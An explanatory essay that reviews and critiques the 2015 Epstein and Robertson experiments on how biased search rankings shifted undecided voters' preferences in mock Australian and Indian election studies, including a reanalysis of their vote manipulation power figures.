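# Search rankings and political opinion: the Epstein and Robertson experiments of 2015 and what they mean for algorithmic ranking

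## How ranked search results guide readers, and the question Epstein and Robertson asked

The search engine manipulation effect, or SEME, is a change in people's opinions caused by search results ranked in an order that favours one side. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, two researchers in California, named the effect in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), published that August in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Epstein reprinted the paper in full in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The paper describes five experiments in which undecided voters researched candidates on an imitation search engine whose rankings the researchers controlled. The voters said whom they would vote for both before and after searching. Their preferences moved towards the candidate whose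 pages came first. The shift was strong when voters did not know the candidates, and much weaker when Indian voters looked up politicians they already knew.

The finding matters to politics because so many people search with Google. Its share of general search exceeded 90% for years in most countries of the European Economic Area, according to *Antitrust* (2017), the European Commission's press release announcing a fine against the company.

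### The results page and the clicks it draws

A search engine finds pages that match a query, scores them, and lists them from highest score to lowest, typically ten to a page. For each result, the reader sees a title and a short excerpt. The scoring is hidden, and Epstein and Robertson write that users generally have no idea how it works.

Most readers click on results near the top of the ranking. According to figures that the 2015 paper took from Chitika, an online advertising firm, the first page of results received 91.5% of clicks, the first result alone 32.5%, and the second 17.6%. The last result on the first page received 140% more clicks than the next one, at the top of the second page. Donnini's *The Value of Google Result Positioning*, written for Chitika, explains how the firm produced such figures. It took ad impressions from one week in May 2013, on pages that people had reached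 from Google, and read each page's position in the ranking from the referring address. The figures therefore cover only sites that carried those ads. Donnini mentions tens of millions of impressions, while Epstein and Robertson write of about 300 million clicks, and neither text explains the difference.

These numbers are now out of date, and shares of clicks describe only the people who still click. In the first four months of 2026, 68% of Google searches in the United States ended without a click, up from about 60% in 2024, according to Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026*.

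The 2013 pattern could also have arisen because a search engine that works well usually puts the best result first. Measuring the effect of position alone requires moving a result and keeping everything else the same. When the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service, it relied on evidence of this kind, which showed that moving the first result to third place cut its clicks by about half. For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues tracked the eyes of college students as they searched. Some students saw Google's real order, some saw the top two results swapped, and some saw all the results in reverse order. The students still strongly favoured the higher links, even when the text beneath them was less relevant to the task. A later study revisited the experiment, and its title summarises the result: *We still trust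 in Google, but less than 10 years ago*.

Following the ranking can be sensible for someone in a hurry. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models a searcher who knows that rank carries information about relevance and uses it accordingly. Epstein's own group prefers an explanation from habit. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* argues that people learn to trust the top results because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is nearly always at the top. On either explanation, the problem is that people build up their trust on questions with a correct answer, such as the capital of Kentucky, and may then carry it over to the question of which candidate would govern better.

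It is less certain how closely people follow the ranking when they look for news. Ulloa and Kacperski (2022), in *Search engine effects on news consumption*, recorded the browsing of 280 people for about two months in 2021. Participants chose the top result 47% of the time when it led to something other than news, but 32% of the time when it led to a news article. Rank still predicted which article people opened, but their familiarity with the outlet did not. Because the study did not rearrange the results, it cannot fully separate the effect of position from that of relevance. But it suggests that click figures for all searches overstate how closely people follow the ranking when they read news.

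### Order effects on the ballot

Psychologists call it an order effect when rearranging the same items in a list changes people's judgement. People tend to remember the first items on a list (primacy) and the last ones (recency) better than those in the middle. Primacy can also affect opinion. In politics, the best place to measure this is the ballot paper, because some American states decide the order of names by lot.

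California is one of them. Before every election the state draws the letters of the alphabet at random, and ballots list the candidates in that order. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, used this lottery to study more than 29,000 local elections between 1995 and 2021. Candidates at the top of the ballot won 33% of the vote on average and the others 22.9%. Most of that gap arises because first-placed candidates come disproportionately from small races, where the average share is larger. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with one in eight in an eight-person race. Once Freeder and colleagues allowed for the number of candidates, first place was worth 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points of the vote. It also raised the chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points, since a small bonus is enough to decide a close race.

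The bonus was largest for obscure offices such as clerk, treasurer and school board member. It was smaller for mayors, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero. This fits the usual explanation that voters who know little about the candidates choose the first acceptable name.

Other ballot studies differ on the size of the effect, and some on whether it is general. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, a review of the research, cites an estimate that George W. Bush gained almost ten points in California in 2000 from being listed first instead of last. It also cites work on the state's 1998 general election that found some candidates lost votes by being listed first, and a study of statewide general elections in which order seemed to matter only for minor-party candidates.

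Epstein and Robertson reasonably used the ballot research as grounds for expecting an effect in search, but the two kinds of list work differently. On a ballot, the voter simply marks a name, whereas the order of search results influences which pages the voter opens and reads. Someone who changes their mind after a search may be responding to the position of the results, or may have read more on one side, which is an exposure effect. Later experiments separated the two.

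### Ranking bias is not slanted content

Suppose two candidates, Hart and Lowe, are running for mayor, and a search for the election brings up six pages. Two favour Hart, two favour Lowe, and two favour neither.

| Position | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Editorial endorsing Hart | Editorial endorsing Lowe |
| 2 | Praise for Hart's budget | Praise for Lowe's school plan |
| 3 | Comparison of both programmes | Dates of the debates |
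| 4 | Dates of the debates | Comparison of both programmes |
| 5 | Praise for Lowe's school plan | Praise for Hart's budget |
| 6 | Editorial endorsing Lowe | Editorial endorsing Hart |

Both columns list the same six pages, word for word, in different orders. If readers clicked as they did in Chitika's 2013 data, about half of all clicks would go to the top two places. Those clicks would go to pages favouring Hart in the first order and to pages favouring Lowe in the second. Ranking bias means putting pages that favour one side above pages that favour the other, whatever the pages themselves say. It differs from slanted content, such as a version of the comparison rewritten to flatter Hart, which would be slanted at any position.

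Researchers have studied slanted content for longer than they have studied biased rankings. Epstein and Robertson cite a 2007 study by DellaVigna and Kaplan, who estimated that Fox News, a conservative television network, shifted 10,757 votes in Florida in the 2000 presidential election. The Republican candidate won the state by 537 votes. Epstein and Robertson thought ranking bias could be far more powerful. They argued that broadcasters and newspapers compete, so a candidate whom one outlet treats badly can turn to another, whereas a single company controls search rankings in most countries. They compared this to a country in which Fox News was the only television network. The comparison is apt for rankings, because a candidate gains little from a fairer order on a rival search engine that hardly anyone uses, but not for voters, who can still learn about candidates from television, friends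 and campaign leaflets.

Rankings can also become biased without anyone at the company intending it, because an algorithm that rewards popular pages may put pages supporting one candidate at the top. Epstein and Robertson were worried about this case too.

### What the two researchers asked

Epstein and Robertson knew of no earlier study that had tested whether someone could sway an election by deliberately rearranging search results. They mainly asked whether biased rankings would change the opinions and voting preferences of undecided voters, and by how much. They also wanted to know whether some groups would be influenced more than others, whether people would notice the bias, and what difference it would make if voters already knew the candidates.

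In all five experiments, participants rated the candidates and named their choice, researched the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then answered the same questions again. Kadoodle worked like a real search engine and linked to real web pages. Epstein and Robertson randomly assigned each participant to a ranking. In the four experiments that used an Australian election, a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate. In the Indian experiment, each of three groups saw an order that favoured a different politician. Within each experiment, every participant had the same results and pages available and only the order varied, so the design tested the effect of biased ranking while holding any slant in the content constant.

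### Laboratory, online and field experiments, and audits

Three of the five experiments took place in a laboratory in San Diego, with 102 people in each. Researchers control nearly everything in a laboratory, so if the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the ranking caused the difference. But a laboratory experiment cannot show whether the same thing happens to people who search at home for their own reasons, hear from the campaigns every day, and vote weeks later.

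An online experiment still assigns people at random but reaches them through their own computers. Epstein and Robertson recruited 2,100 Americans from all 50 states through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The sample was larger and more varied than a laboratory's, but the researchers had less control over attention. Participants spent about five minutes on the mock search engine, compared with more than ten in San Diego. The task was also still artificial, even at home, because participants were paid to do the research.

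In a field experiment, researchers randomly vary part of a real service while people use it in ordinary life. TechWyse's *68% of U.S. Google Searches Ended Without a Click in Early 2026* describes one by Agarwal and Sen. For two weeks, 1,065 Americans either saw or did not see the AI-written summaries that Google places above its results. The summaries raised the share of searches ending without a click from 54% to 72%. Such an experiment measures how a change affects real users, but only through the outcomes researchers can record, and clicks are much easier to record than votes. Doing the same with candidate rankings before an election would raise an ethical problem, because the experiment might alter the election's result.

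An audit is a systematic record of what a ranking system displays. The European Commission used such records in the shopping case, where even the highest-ranked rival to Google's own service appeared, on average, only on page four. An audit can show that a ranking is biased, but it does not measure how the ranking affected anyone's opinions. An experiment can measure that effect, but the ranking it tests may be one that no real search engine has ever shown.

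Of the 2015 experiments, only the Indian one took place during a live campaign, the 2014 election to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Its 2,150 participants had not yet voted, and most of them knew the candidates well, which made it a harder test than asking Americans about an old Australian election. But they too searched on the mock engine, and Epstein and Robertson recorded whom they said they would vote for, without observing their actual votes. It was an online experiment run during an election, so writers are wrong to call the 2015 experiments "field studies", as they often do.

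### The authors and their funding

Epstein is a senior research psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, a nonprofit organisation in Vista, California. Robertson gave the same affiliation in 2015. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, a follow-up by Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), lists him at Northeastern University.

Epstein's own institute paid for the 2015 research, and its review board gave ethical approval. Epstein and Robertson declared no conflict of interest. Outside scrutiny came from the journal, which received the manuscript in October 2014, appointed Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University as guest editor, and accepted the paper the following July. Epstein and Robertson published the data from all five experiments with the paper so that others could check the calculations. The in-house funding is a good reason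 to give extra weight to replications by people outside the institute, though it does not make the results wrong.

The press linked the finding to Google and the next American election. Within weeks, Addady (2015) reported in *Fortune*, in *Researchers claim that Google could ‘rig the 2016 election’*, that the two researchers had concluded from their experiments that the company had this power. The experiments used real search results in an order Epstein and Robertson had chosen, not Google's own rankings.

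## The experiments with an Australian election: San Diego and the United States online

In four of the five experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Gillard was the Labor prime minister and Abbott led the conservative opposition. The participants knew almost nothing about either. In San Diego, they rated their familiarity with the two at 1.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

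The researchers picked this election because Americans would be unfamiliar with it. They wanted participants with no loyalty to either side, so that any preference at the end would come from the session. Epstein later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he counts as undecided both people who have not made up their minds and people to whom he deliberately shows an election they do not know. Using a past election also avoided an ethical problem, since the experiments could not change its result.

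### What the participants did

For the San Diego experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited people through newspaper and online advertisements and notices in recreation centres for older people, and paid each person $25. They screened applicants to get a sample that resembled American voters, but the sample only partly resembled them. About 61% of participants had no job, compared with 40% of voters, and 22% had incomes under $10,000, compared with fewer than 4% of voters.

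Each participant read a short biography of each candidate, then rated both from 1 to 10 on three questions: their overall impression, how much they trusted the candidate, and how much they liked him or her. Participants next answered on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5, with one candidate at each end. Finally, they had to say which of the two they would vote for if the election were held that day, even if they had no preference. The researchers varied which name came first.

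Participants then had up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, which offered 30 results on five pages. They could open any result, move between pages, and stop whenever they felt ready to decide. The results opened copies of web pages with the links disabled, so participants could not click through to other sites. They clicked less often on lower-ranked results and spent less time reading them. The pattern of clicks in San Diego correlated at 0.90 with the Chitika figures for real searches, which suggests that people used Kadoodle much as they would have used Google.

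After searching and then answering the questions again, participants were asked on the computer whether anything about the search rankings had "bothered" them, and were given space to explain. Neither the participants nor the assistants who supervised them knew the hypothesis or who was in which group.

### How the researchers ordered the 30 pages

Three independent observers rated the pages for how they portrayed the two candidates, and Epstein and Robertson used the ratings to rank them. The Gillard ranking began with the pages most favourable to her, continued with pages that favoured neither candidate, and ended with the pages most favourable to Abbott. The Abbott ranking reversed this order. For the control group, the researchers alternated pages favouring each candidate.

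Epstein and colleagues described the scoring more fully in their 2017 follow-up, which used a British election. Four raters scored each page from −5 to +5, and the researchers kept the 15 pages that most strongly favoured each candidate. They acknowledged that they had tested the largest bias they could build and that the effect of a subtler one was unclear. For this and other reasons, they described their results as an upper bound. The same caution applies to the 2015 experiments, because sorting all the pages by the candidate they favour is also extreme. Without a mask, someone who viewed only the first page of the Gillard ranking would see six results favouring her and none favouring Abbott.

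### Vote manipulation power in San Diego

Epstein and Robertson summarised each experiment with a measure they called vote manipulation power, or VMP. Let x be the number of people in the two bias groups who chose the candidate their ranking favoured before they had searched, and let x′ be the number who did so afterwards. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) / x.

In experiment 1, each of the three groups had 34 people. Before searching, 8 people in the Gillard group chose Gillard and 23 in the Abbott group chose Abbott, so x = 8 + 23 = 31. Afterwards the numbers were 22 and 24, so x′ = 46. The favoured candidates gained 15 votes on a base of 31, which gives a VMP of 48.4%. VMP measures the growth in the favoured candidates' support, and here it is much larger than the share of participants who changed sides.

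The next two experiments added a mask, which was a result near the top of the list that favoured the other candidate. In experiment 2, the researchers swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, so five of the six results on the first page favoured one candidate and one favoured the other. In experiment 3, they swapped positions 3 and 28, which put the mask one place higher, where more people would see it and take it seriously.

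| Experiment | Positions swapped | x (before) | x′ (after) | VMP | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 30.8% to 66.0% |
| 2 | 4 and 27 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 46.1% to 80.6% |
| 3 | 3 and 28 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 19.4% to 53.9% |

The results don't show that a mild mask makes the bias more persuasive, because the intervals overlap too much. The intervals are also probably too narrow. They match the formula for a simple proportion, which treats the 15 extra votes as if they came from among the 31 original supporters, when they actually came from people who had first chosen the other candidate.

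The results look less steady when the two candidates are considered separately. Zweig did this for experiment 1 in *Watching the watchers*, a critique on the website of the organisation AlgorithmWatch. Gillard gained 14 votes from the ranking that favoured her, while Abbott gained only one from the ranking that favoured him. Zweig also objected that Epstein and Robertson had not used the control group as a baseline. Doing so widens the gap between the candidates, because the control group moved three votes towards Abbott after seeing a balanced list. Abbott therefore did slightly worse with a ranking in his favour than with a balanced one.

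In experiment 2, the control group instead moved eight votes towards Gillard, so the 11 votes she gained with the ranking that favoured her were only three more than she gained with a balanced one. Abbott gained eight votes with the ranking that favoured him and lost eight with the balanced one. Epstein told the Senate Judiciary Committee that preferences in control groups typically shift "very little or not at all", but the net shift in this control group was almost a quarter of its members.

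Chance can strongly affect results in groups of 34. The groups in Experiment 1 also differed from the start, as only 8 people in the Gillard group chose her before searching, compared with 17 in the control group. People who know nothing about two candidates are close to guessing, so a group that happens to favour one heavily will tend to move towards an even split when asked again. Some of Gillard's 14 votes may have come from this shift.

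Experiment 3, which used the strongest mask, produced the weakest result. After the search, 22 people in the Gillard group chose Gillard, as did 15 in the Abbott group and 15 in the control group. These differences were not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce differences at least this large about one time in seven. The VMP was still significant because Epstein and Robertson used a different test for it, McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who switched to the favoured candidate with the number who switched away. Comparing each person's answers before and after the search removes the effect of initial differences between groups, but it leaves out the control group.

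The groups in experiment 3 differed clearly on the 11-point scale, so the ranking probably had some influence. But the experiment was weak evidence about votes. Epstein and Robertson warned that small samples from one city limited how far the three results applied and might have exaggerated the effect.

### The same experiment with 2,100 people

They addressed that worry by repeating experiment 3 online with the same mask and about 20 times as many people, 700 in each group. They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace and paid them $1 each. These participants were younger than those in San Diego, with an average age of 34, and half called themselves liberal.

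| Ranking | Gillard before | Abbott before | Gillard after | Abbott after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Gillard | 317 | 383 | 489 | 211 |
| Favouring Abbott | 316 | 384 | 228 | 472 |
| Favouring neither | 333 | 367 | 377 | 323 |

Here x = 317 + 384 = 701 and x′ = 489 + 472 = 961, so the VMP was 37.1%, with an interval from 33.5% to 40.7%. This is almost the same as in experiment 3, but this time the differences between the three groups after the search were far larger than chance could explain. This experiment deserves the most weight of all the evidence from the Australian election.

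Gillard gained 172 votes from her ranking and Abbott only 88 from his. But the control group also moved 44 votes towards Gillard, which Zweig took as a sign that people thought she was the better candidate once they had read about both. Correcting for that drift, the gain from the rankings was 128 votes for Gillard and 132 for Abbott. A general drift towards one candidate adds to one group's gain and takes about as much from the other's, so it cancels out when the two gains are added together. The results from the control group, which Epstein and Robertson left out of their formula, therefore support their finding.

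The control group also affects how the candidates' ratings should be read. In the Gillard group, the average impression of Gillard fell slightly, from 7.13 to 6.87, while that of Abbott fell from 7.40 to 4.61. In the Abbott group, the average impression of Abbott fell from 7.36 to 6.88 and that of Gillard from 7.12 to 4.95. Both candidates' ratings also fell in the control group. Epstein and Robertson's main table gives differences from the control group, so the favoured candidate appears to have gained.

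Reading about the two politicians seems to have lowered people's opinion of both, and a favourable ranking seems to have prevented most of the drop for one of them. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee, Mohr and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern in a later ranking experiment, where the average impression of the favoured candidate fell by 0.20 points and that of the rival by 2.65. This may be because many pages favour a politician mainly by attacking the opponent.

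On the 11-point scale, Epstein and Robertson reported that the two bias groups diverged by 3.03 points in the online experiment. Epstein and colleagues later compared this with their own figure of 2.71, which was the distance between the two groups' average answers after the search, one on each side of zero. If the 2015 figure means the same, each group moved by roughly a point and a half on a scale that spans ten points. The typical participant ended up leaning towards a candidate but was far from being a committed supporter.

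Mechanical Turk workers are not typical voters, so Epstein and Robertson also reweighted the results to match the census on age, sex, race and education. People from groups that were scarce in the sample, such as older voters, counted for more. Adjusting for these four characteristics made little difference to the VMP, which was 36.7% by one method and 33.5% by another based on regression.

The weights did not include politics, however. Only 16% of the participants were Republicans, and their VMP was 54.4%, compared with 37.7% for Democrats. A sample with the normal share of Republicans might have shown a larger effect. The widely quoted figure of 80% comes from an even smaller subgroup, moderate Republicans. Weighting also cannot correct for any other differences between people who do small online tasks for a dollar and people who do not.

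### How many people noticed the bias

Epstein and Robertson did not ask participants whether the rankings were biased, because a leading question can put the idea into people's heads. They counted someone as aware of the bias only if that person ticked a box saying that something about the rankings bothered them, and then wrote a comment containing a word or phrase from a list that included "biased", "slanted", "skewed", "pro Gillard" and "mainly negative".

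By this measure, 75% of people in the bias groups showed no awareness in experiment 1, which had no mask (17 of 68 noticed). The figure was 85% in experiment 2, which had the mild mask (10 of 68 noticed), and 100% in experiment 3, which had the stronger one. In the online experiment, it was 91.4% (120 of 1,400 noticed).

The researchers acknowledged that these figures are probably too low. The figures leave out anyone who saw that every top result praised Gillard but was not bothered because they assumed search engines work that way, and anyone who complained in words outside the list. In their follow-up, Epstein and colleagues called the same measure a lower bound. But the figures could also be too high, because phrases on the list such as "all negative" and "nothing positive" might describe the articles rather than their order. Epstein and Robertson did not publish a figure for the control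 group, which would have shown how often people complain of bias in a balanced list.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* reports in its summary that a mask can keep people from showing any awareness of the manipulation. For the Australian election, that finding rests on the 68 people in experiment 3. The same mask worked less well online, where about one person in twelve noticed the manipulation. At that rate, about six of the 68 people in San Diego would have noticed it. Epstein and Robertson thought the difference arose because the online participants were more used to the internet.

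Many more people may notice the bias without a mask. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used unmasked rankings on three subjects other than elections, and 38.2%, 50.3% and 28.6% of people in the bias groups noticed. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* nonetheless summarizes the 2015 research as having shifted voters "without their knowledge". That is true of most participants who saw the masked rankings, but it is too sweeping for experiment 1, where at least a quarter of the people in the bias groups noticed the bias.

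### Did noticing the bias make it stronger?

In the online experiment, the VMP was 45.0% among people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.3% among those who did not. Epstein and Robertson wrote that awareness "seemed to enhance" the effect, perhaps because people trust search rankings so much that they take a lopsided list as proof that one candidate is better. *Search Engine Agendas*, a news report on the research in Communications of the ACM, repeated the explanation that people apparently felt there must be a good reason for the bias.

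The 2015 evidence that people who were aware of the bias shifted more than the others is thin. The confidence interval for their shift, 32.4% to 57.6%, contains the whole interval for everyone else, 32.6% to 40.1%. The width of the first interval implies that 60 of the 120 aware people initially chose the favoured candidate, who then gained 27 votes in this group. At the others' rate, the gain would have been about 22, so the claim depends on roughly five votes. The gap between the two groups is about 1.3 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two.

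People who notice the bias may still shift more than those who don't. In the follow-up with a British election, Epstein and colleagues found a larger gap between the two groups, 67.9% against 36.8%, which was statistically significant. But neither study randomly assigned who would notice the bias, so neither could show that noticing it caused the larger shift. People who read the top pages closely might be more likely to notice that the pages were one-sided and also more likely to be persuaded by them. When Epstein and colleagues displayed a warning about the bias, the effect shrank. It is safer to conclude only that people who noticed the bias without a warning were not protected from it.

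### Could participants guess what the researchers wanted?

In psychology, demand characteristics are cues that reveal a study's purpose to participants and tempt them to behave accordingly. These experiments had several such cues. Participants answered the same questions before and after searching, so they could easily guess that the researchers were looking for a change. The instructions may also have encouraged a change. In the 2017 version, Epstein and colleagues told participants that their goal was to clarify their own views to better decide which candidate "deserves your vote".

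But none of this pointed towards a particular candidate, and the control group went through the same steps. To produce the effect by trying to please the researchers, participants would have had to work out which candidate their list favoured and choose that candidate. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the 1,280 online participants who showed no awareness of the bias still had a VMP of 36.3%.

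Part of the result could come from participants who guessed the study's purpose and cooperated. Some people must have noticed the bias without meeting the researchers' strict test for awareness, and they may have cooperated. The shift was larger among people who did meet the test, which is also what one would expect if some of them were cooperating. The assistants did not know the hypothesis, so they could not hint at it, but participants could still have guessed it themselves.

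A further difficulty is that the experiments measured the effect of a ranking when it was almost the only source of information. Participants had two short biographies and a list of 30 results, and the researchers had asked them to reach a decision. In 2017 the researchers told participants not to use any other search engine, and nothing suggests that participants in 2015 had other sources either.

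### Choosing between two strangers

Participants first chose between Gillard and Abbott after reading a few lines about each, so many must have more or less guessed. They chose again after several minutes of reading. Someone who had just read a series of articles that made Gillard look like the better candidate had some reason to prefer her, and could switch to her without giving up any conviction. Zweig found it unsurprising that almost any information would influence people who had no stake in the election.

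The objection is a good reason not to treat 37.1% as a measure of how easily search engines can convert voters, but it does less to weaken the basic finding. Every participant could open the same 30 pages, and the order was randomly assigned, yet 70% of the Gillard group chose Gillard, compared with only 33% of the Abbott group. For people unfamiliar with the candidates, the order of the list had a large influence on which one they preferred. The experiment did not test whether that preference lasted, since participants gave their second answer right after the search. Epstein and Robertson accepted that the effect might be temporary.

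In the online experiment, the rankings seemed to have less effect on people who knew more about the candidates. Participants who rated their familiarity with the candidates below 5 out of 10 had a VMP of 38.7%, while those who reported more familiarity had a VMP of 19.3%. The difference was statistically significant, and it fits the ballot research, which found that the order of names matters most for obscure offices. But few Americans claimed to know much about Australian politics. Judging by the interval for the more familiar group, from 9.1% to 29.5%, only about 57 of its members began by choosing the favoured candidate, and the rankings added about 11 votes. The more familiar participants may also have differed from the others in ways besides knowledge, such as their interest in politics generally.

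Even these participants could not vote in the Australian election and had not lived through the campaign. Epstein and Robertson thought that campaigning and familiarity with the candidates could each weaken or cancel the effect, so they needed to test it on voters who were about to go to the polls.

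## The experiment during India's 2014 election

In the spring of 2014, Epstein and Robertson ran their experiment in India with people who were about to vote. The country was electing a new Lok Sabha, and more than 800 million people were eligible to vote. The main contenders were Narendra Modi of the opposition Bharatiya Janata Party, Rahul Gandhi of the governing Congress party, and Arvind Kejriwal, an anti-corruption campaigner who had started a new party.

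### Who took part

The researchers found 2,150 participants through print and online advertisements and online pools of people willing to take part in studies. They looked for English-speaking voters who were undecided and had not yet voted. They paid some participants between $1 and $4. For others, they promised to donate about $1.50 each to a charity that gives free lunches to Indian children. The charity received $1,457, so the donations probably covered close to half of the participants.

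The sample came from 27 of India's 35 states and union territories, but it did not resemble the Indian electorate. About 71% of participants were men, 90% had a university degree, and 94% were under 45. Among literate Indian adults in the 2011 census, 51% were men and 67% were under 45.

These voters knew the candidates well. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated their familiarity with Modi at 8.5 on average, with Gandhi at 7.9 and with Kejriwal at 7.7. The Americans in the online experiment had rated their familiarity with the Australian politicians at 1.9.

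The procedure was otherwise the same as before. Participants spent an average of just under five minutes on Kadoodle. The researchers randomly gave each person a ranking that favoured Gandhi, Kejriwal or Modi, and used no control group. They chose the pages and rankings themselves, and admitted that their understanding of Indian politics was limited. Zweig notes that it is not entirely clear how they built a biased list for three candidates.

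### The votes before and after the search

Each cell gives a candidate's votes before and after the search.

| Ranking | Participants | Gandhi | Kejriwal | Modi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring Gandhi | 709 | 115 → 144 | 164 → 152 | 430 → 413 |
| Favouring Kejriwal | 688 | 112 → 113 | 183 → 199 | 393 → 376 |
| Favouring Modi | 753 | 127 → 117 | 196 → 174 | 430 → 462 |

Before the search, 728 people (x = 115 + 183 + 430) chose the candidate their ranking favoured. Afterwards, 805 did (x′ = 144 + 199 + 462). The increase of 77 gives a VMP of 10.6%, less than a third of the 37.1% in the online experiment with the Australian election.

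Epstein and Robertson gave an interval from 8.3% to 12.8%, which is too narrow for the same reason as their earlier intervals. In all, 133 people switched to the favoured candidate and 56 switched away from him. An interval based on those switches runs from about 7% to 14%, so the effect is still clearly above zero.

The experiment had no control group, so nobody can say how these voters' choices would have changed after reading a balanced list. But each group can serve as a comparison for the other two. Gandhi gained 29 votes with the ranking that favoured him and lost 9 in the other groups combined. Kejriwal gained 16 and lost 34, while Modi gained 32 and lost 34. All three did better when the ranking favoured them, and chance would rarely produce such differences. This is good evidence that the order of results can influence people who already know the candidates.

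The influence was small, though. On the scale from −5 to +5, the average likelihood of voting for Modi rose by 0.33 points in the group whose ranking favoured him. The corresponding gains for Gandhi and Kejriwal were 0.16 and 0.17. People's overall impressions of Gandhi and Kejriwal fell in every group, but least in the group whose ranking favoured that candidate.

Reweighting the results to match the census lowered the VMP slightly, to 9.4% by one method and 9.5% by another. The weights covered age, sex, and residence in a state or union territory, but not education or religion. Religion may have mattered, because the VMP was 30.7% among Christians and 8.7% among Hindus, and Christians made up 12% of the sample but only about 2% of India's population. Judging by the published interval, Christians accounted for about 23 of the 77 extra votes, and the VMP without them would have been about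 8.3%. The researchers compared many overlapping groups, so the difference between Christians and Hindus may partly be chance. The sample's make-up probably did not hide a larger effect.

The Indian data only weakly support the idea that voters' knowledge of the candidates explains the drop in VMP from 37.1% to 10.6%. Participants who rated their familiarity with the candidates below 5 had a VMP of 13.7%, compared with 10.3% for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The less familiar group was also small, and its favoured candidates gained only about seven votes. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the number of candidates, the pages, and the campaign under way in India.

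### Awareness of the bias and a change of rankings

Only ten participants (0.5%) showed awareness of the bias. The researchers again used a strict measure that counted only people who complained about the rankings. Voters in the middle of a campaign may be too used to one-sided articles to complain about them.

Among the ten who noticed, the VMP was 33.3%, which could mean a rise from three votes to four. Epstein and Robertson wrote that awareness "appeared to enhance the effect", as they had after the Australian experiment, but ten people are far too few to show this.

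Midway through the experiment, the researchers hired an Indian consultant who knew which issues mattered to undecided voters. On the consultant's advice, they slightly changed the rankings on 30 April. The VMP was 9.5% among the 1,259 people who took part before the change and 12.3% among the 891 who took part after it.

This comparison is weak evidence that the new rankings were more persuasive, though they may have been. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the old and new versions. India votes in stages, so people who had not yet voted in May lived in places where polling came late. The difference is also small. Based on the published percentages, the favoured candidates went from 443 votes to 485 before the change, and from 285 to 320 after it. At the earlier rate, the later group would have added about 27 votes instead of 35.

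### How 10.6% became 19.8%

The summary of the 2015 paper gives the effect of biased rankings on undecided voters as "20% or more". The effect easily exceeded that figure in the Australian experiments but reached only half of it in the Indian one. Epstein and Robertson then obtained a second figure for India, 19.8%, by removing 56 people from the calculation.

These 56 people had chosen the favoured candidate before the search and someone else afterwards. The researchers called such responses "oppositional" and suggested that some voters might react against a favoured candidate or side with an underdog. Before the removal, all 56 people counted towards x and none towards x′. Taking them out therefore lowers x from 728 to 672 and leaves x′ at 805:

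VMP = (805 − 672) / 672 = 133 / 672 = 19.8%.

A made-up example shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a ranking has no effect, but people sometimes change their answer at random when asked twice. Of 200 voters, 100 first choose the favoured candidate and 100 choose someone else. When they are asked again, ten on each side switch. The favoured candidate has 100 votes before and 100 after, so the VMP is zero. If the ten who left him are excluded, he has 90 votes before and 100 after, and the VMP is 11.1%, although the ranking influenced nobody.

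The same method could also reverse the finding. If the researchers had instead removed the 133 people who moved towards the favoured candidate, x would have stayed at 728, x′ would have fallen to 672, and the VMP would have been −7.7%, as if biased rankings drove voters away from that candidate.

Some of the 56 may have reacted against the ranking, but from their two votes alone we can't distinguish them from people who were wavering, answered carelessly, or read something that changed their minds. The lack of a control group matters most here, because one would have shown how many people switch after a balanced search.

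Epstein and Robertson also cited negative VMPs in some subgroups as evidence of opposition. The lowest was −11.8%, among women who called themselves conservative, which corresponds to a fall from 17 votes to 15. Its interval, from −29.0% to 5.5%, includes zero.

The researchers justified the removal by arguing that a search engine company, which can show different people different rankings, would probably not show biased ones to voters who were likely to react against them. On this reasoning, 19.8% is an estimate of what a company could achieve if it chose its targets well.

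To do that, the company would have to predict before the search who was going to move the wrong way. The researchers identified these people afterward, from their answers. They could have tested the idea by using half of the participants to develop a rule for predicting this from pre-search information. They could then have applied the rule to the other half, excluded the people it flagged, and counted everyone who remained, including those who still switched the wrong way. The paper reports no such test.

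Even perfect prediction would not produce a VMP of 19.8%, because the 56 people would still vote. If they had seen an unbiased list and kept to their first choice, the favoured candidates would have gone from 728 votes to 861, a VMP of 18.3%.

The paper's figure of 24.5% comes from the 891 people who took part after 30 April. Removing 28 of them in the same way raised the VMP from 12.3% to that figure. Epstein and Robertson wrote that they would "presumably have found" this value if they had used better rankings from the start and known about oppositional groups in advance. They concluded that a company using well-targeted rankings could fairly easily reach a VMP of 20% or more in a real election, but the experiment did not demonstrate this.

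Epstein's public accounts of the Indian result have also varied. According to Hot Air's *Research in India suggests Google search results can influence an election* (2014), he reported an average shift of 12.5% when the data covered just over 1,800 people. In *How Google Could Rig the 2016 Election*, an article for general readers available from Transcend Media Service, he wrote that rankings could raise support for any candidate by more than 20%. Across all participants, only Gandhi's support grew that much, rising 25% from a small base. Kejriwal's grew by 9% and Modi's by 7%.

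### How undecided were these voters?

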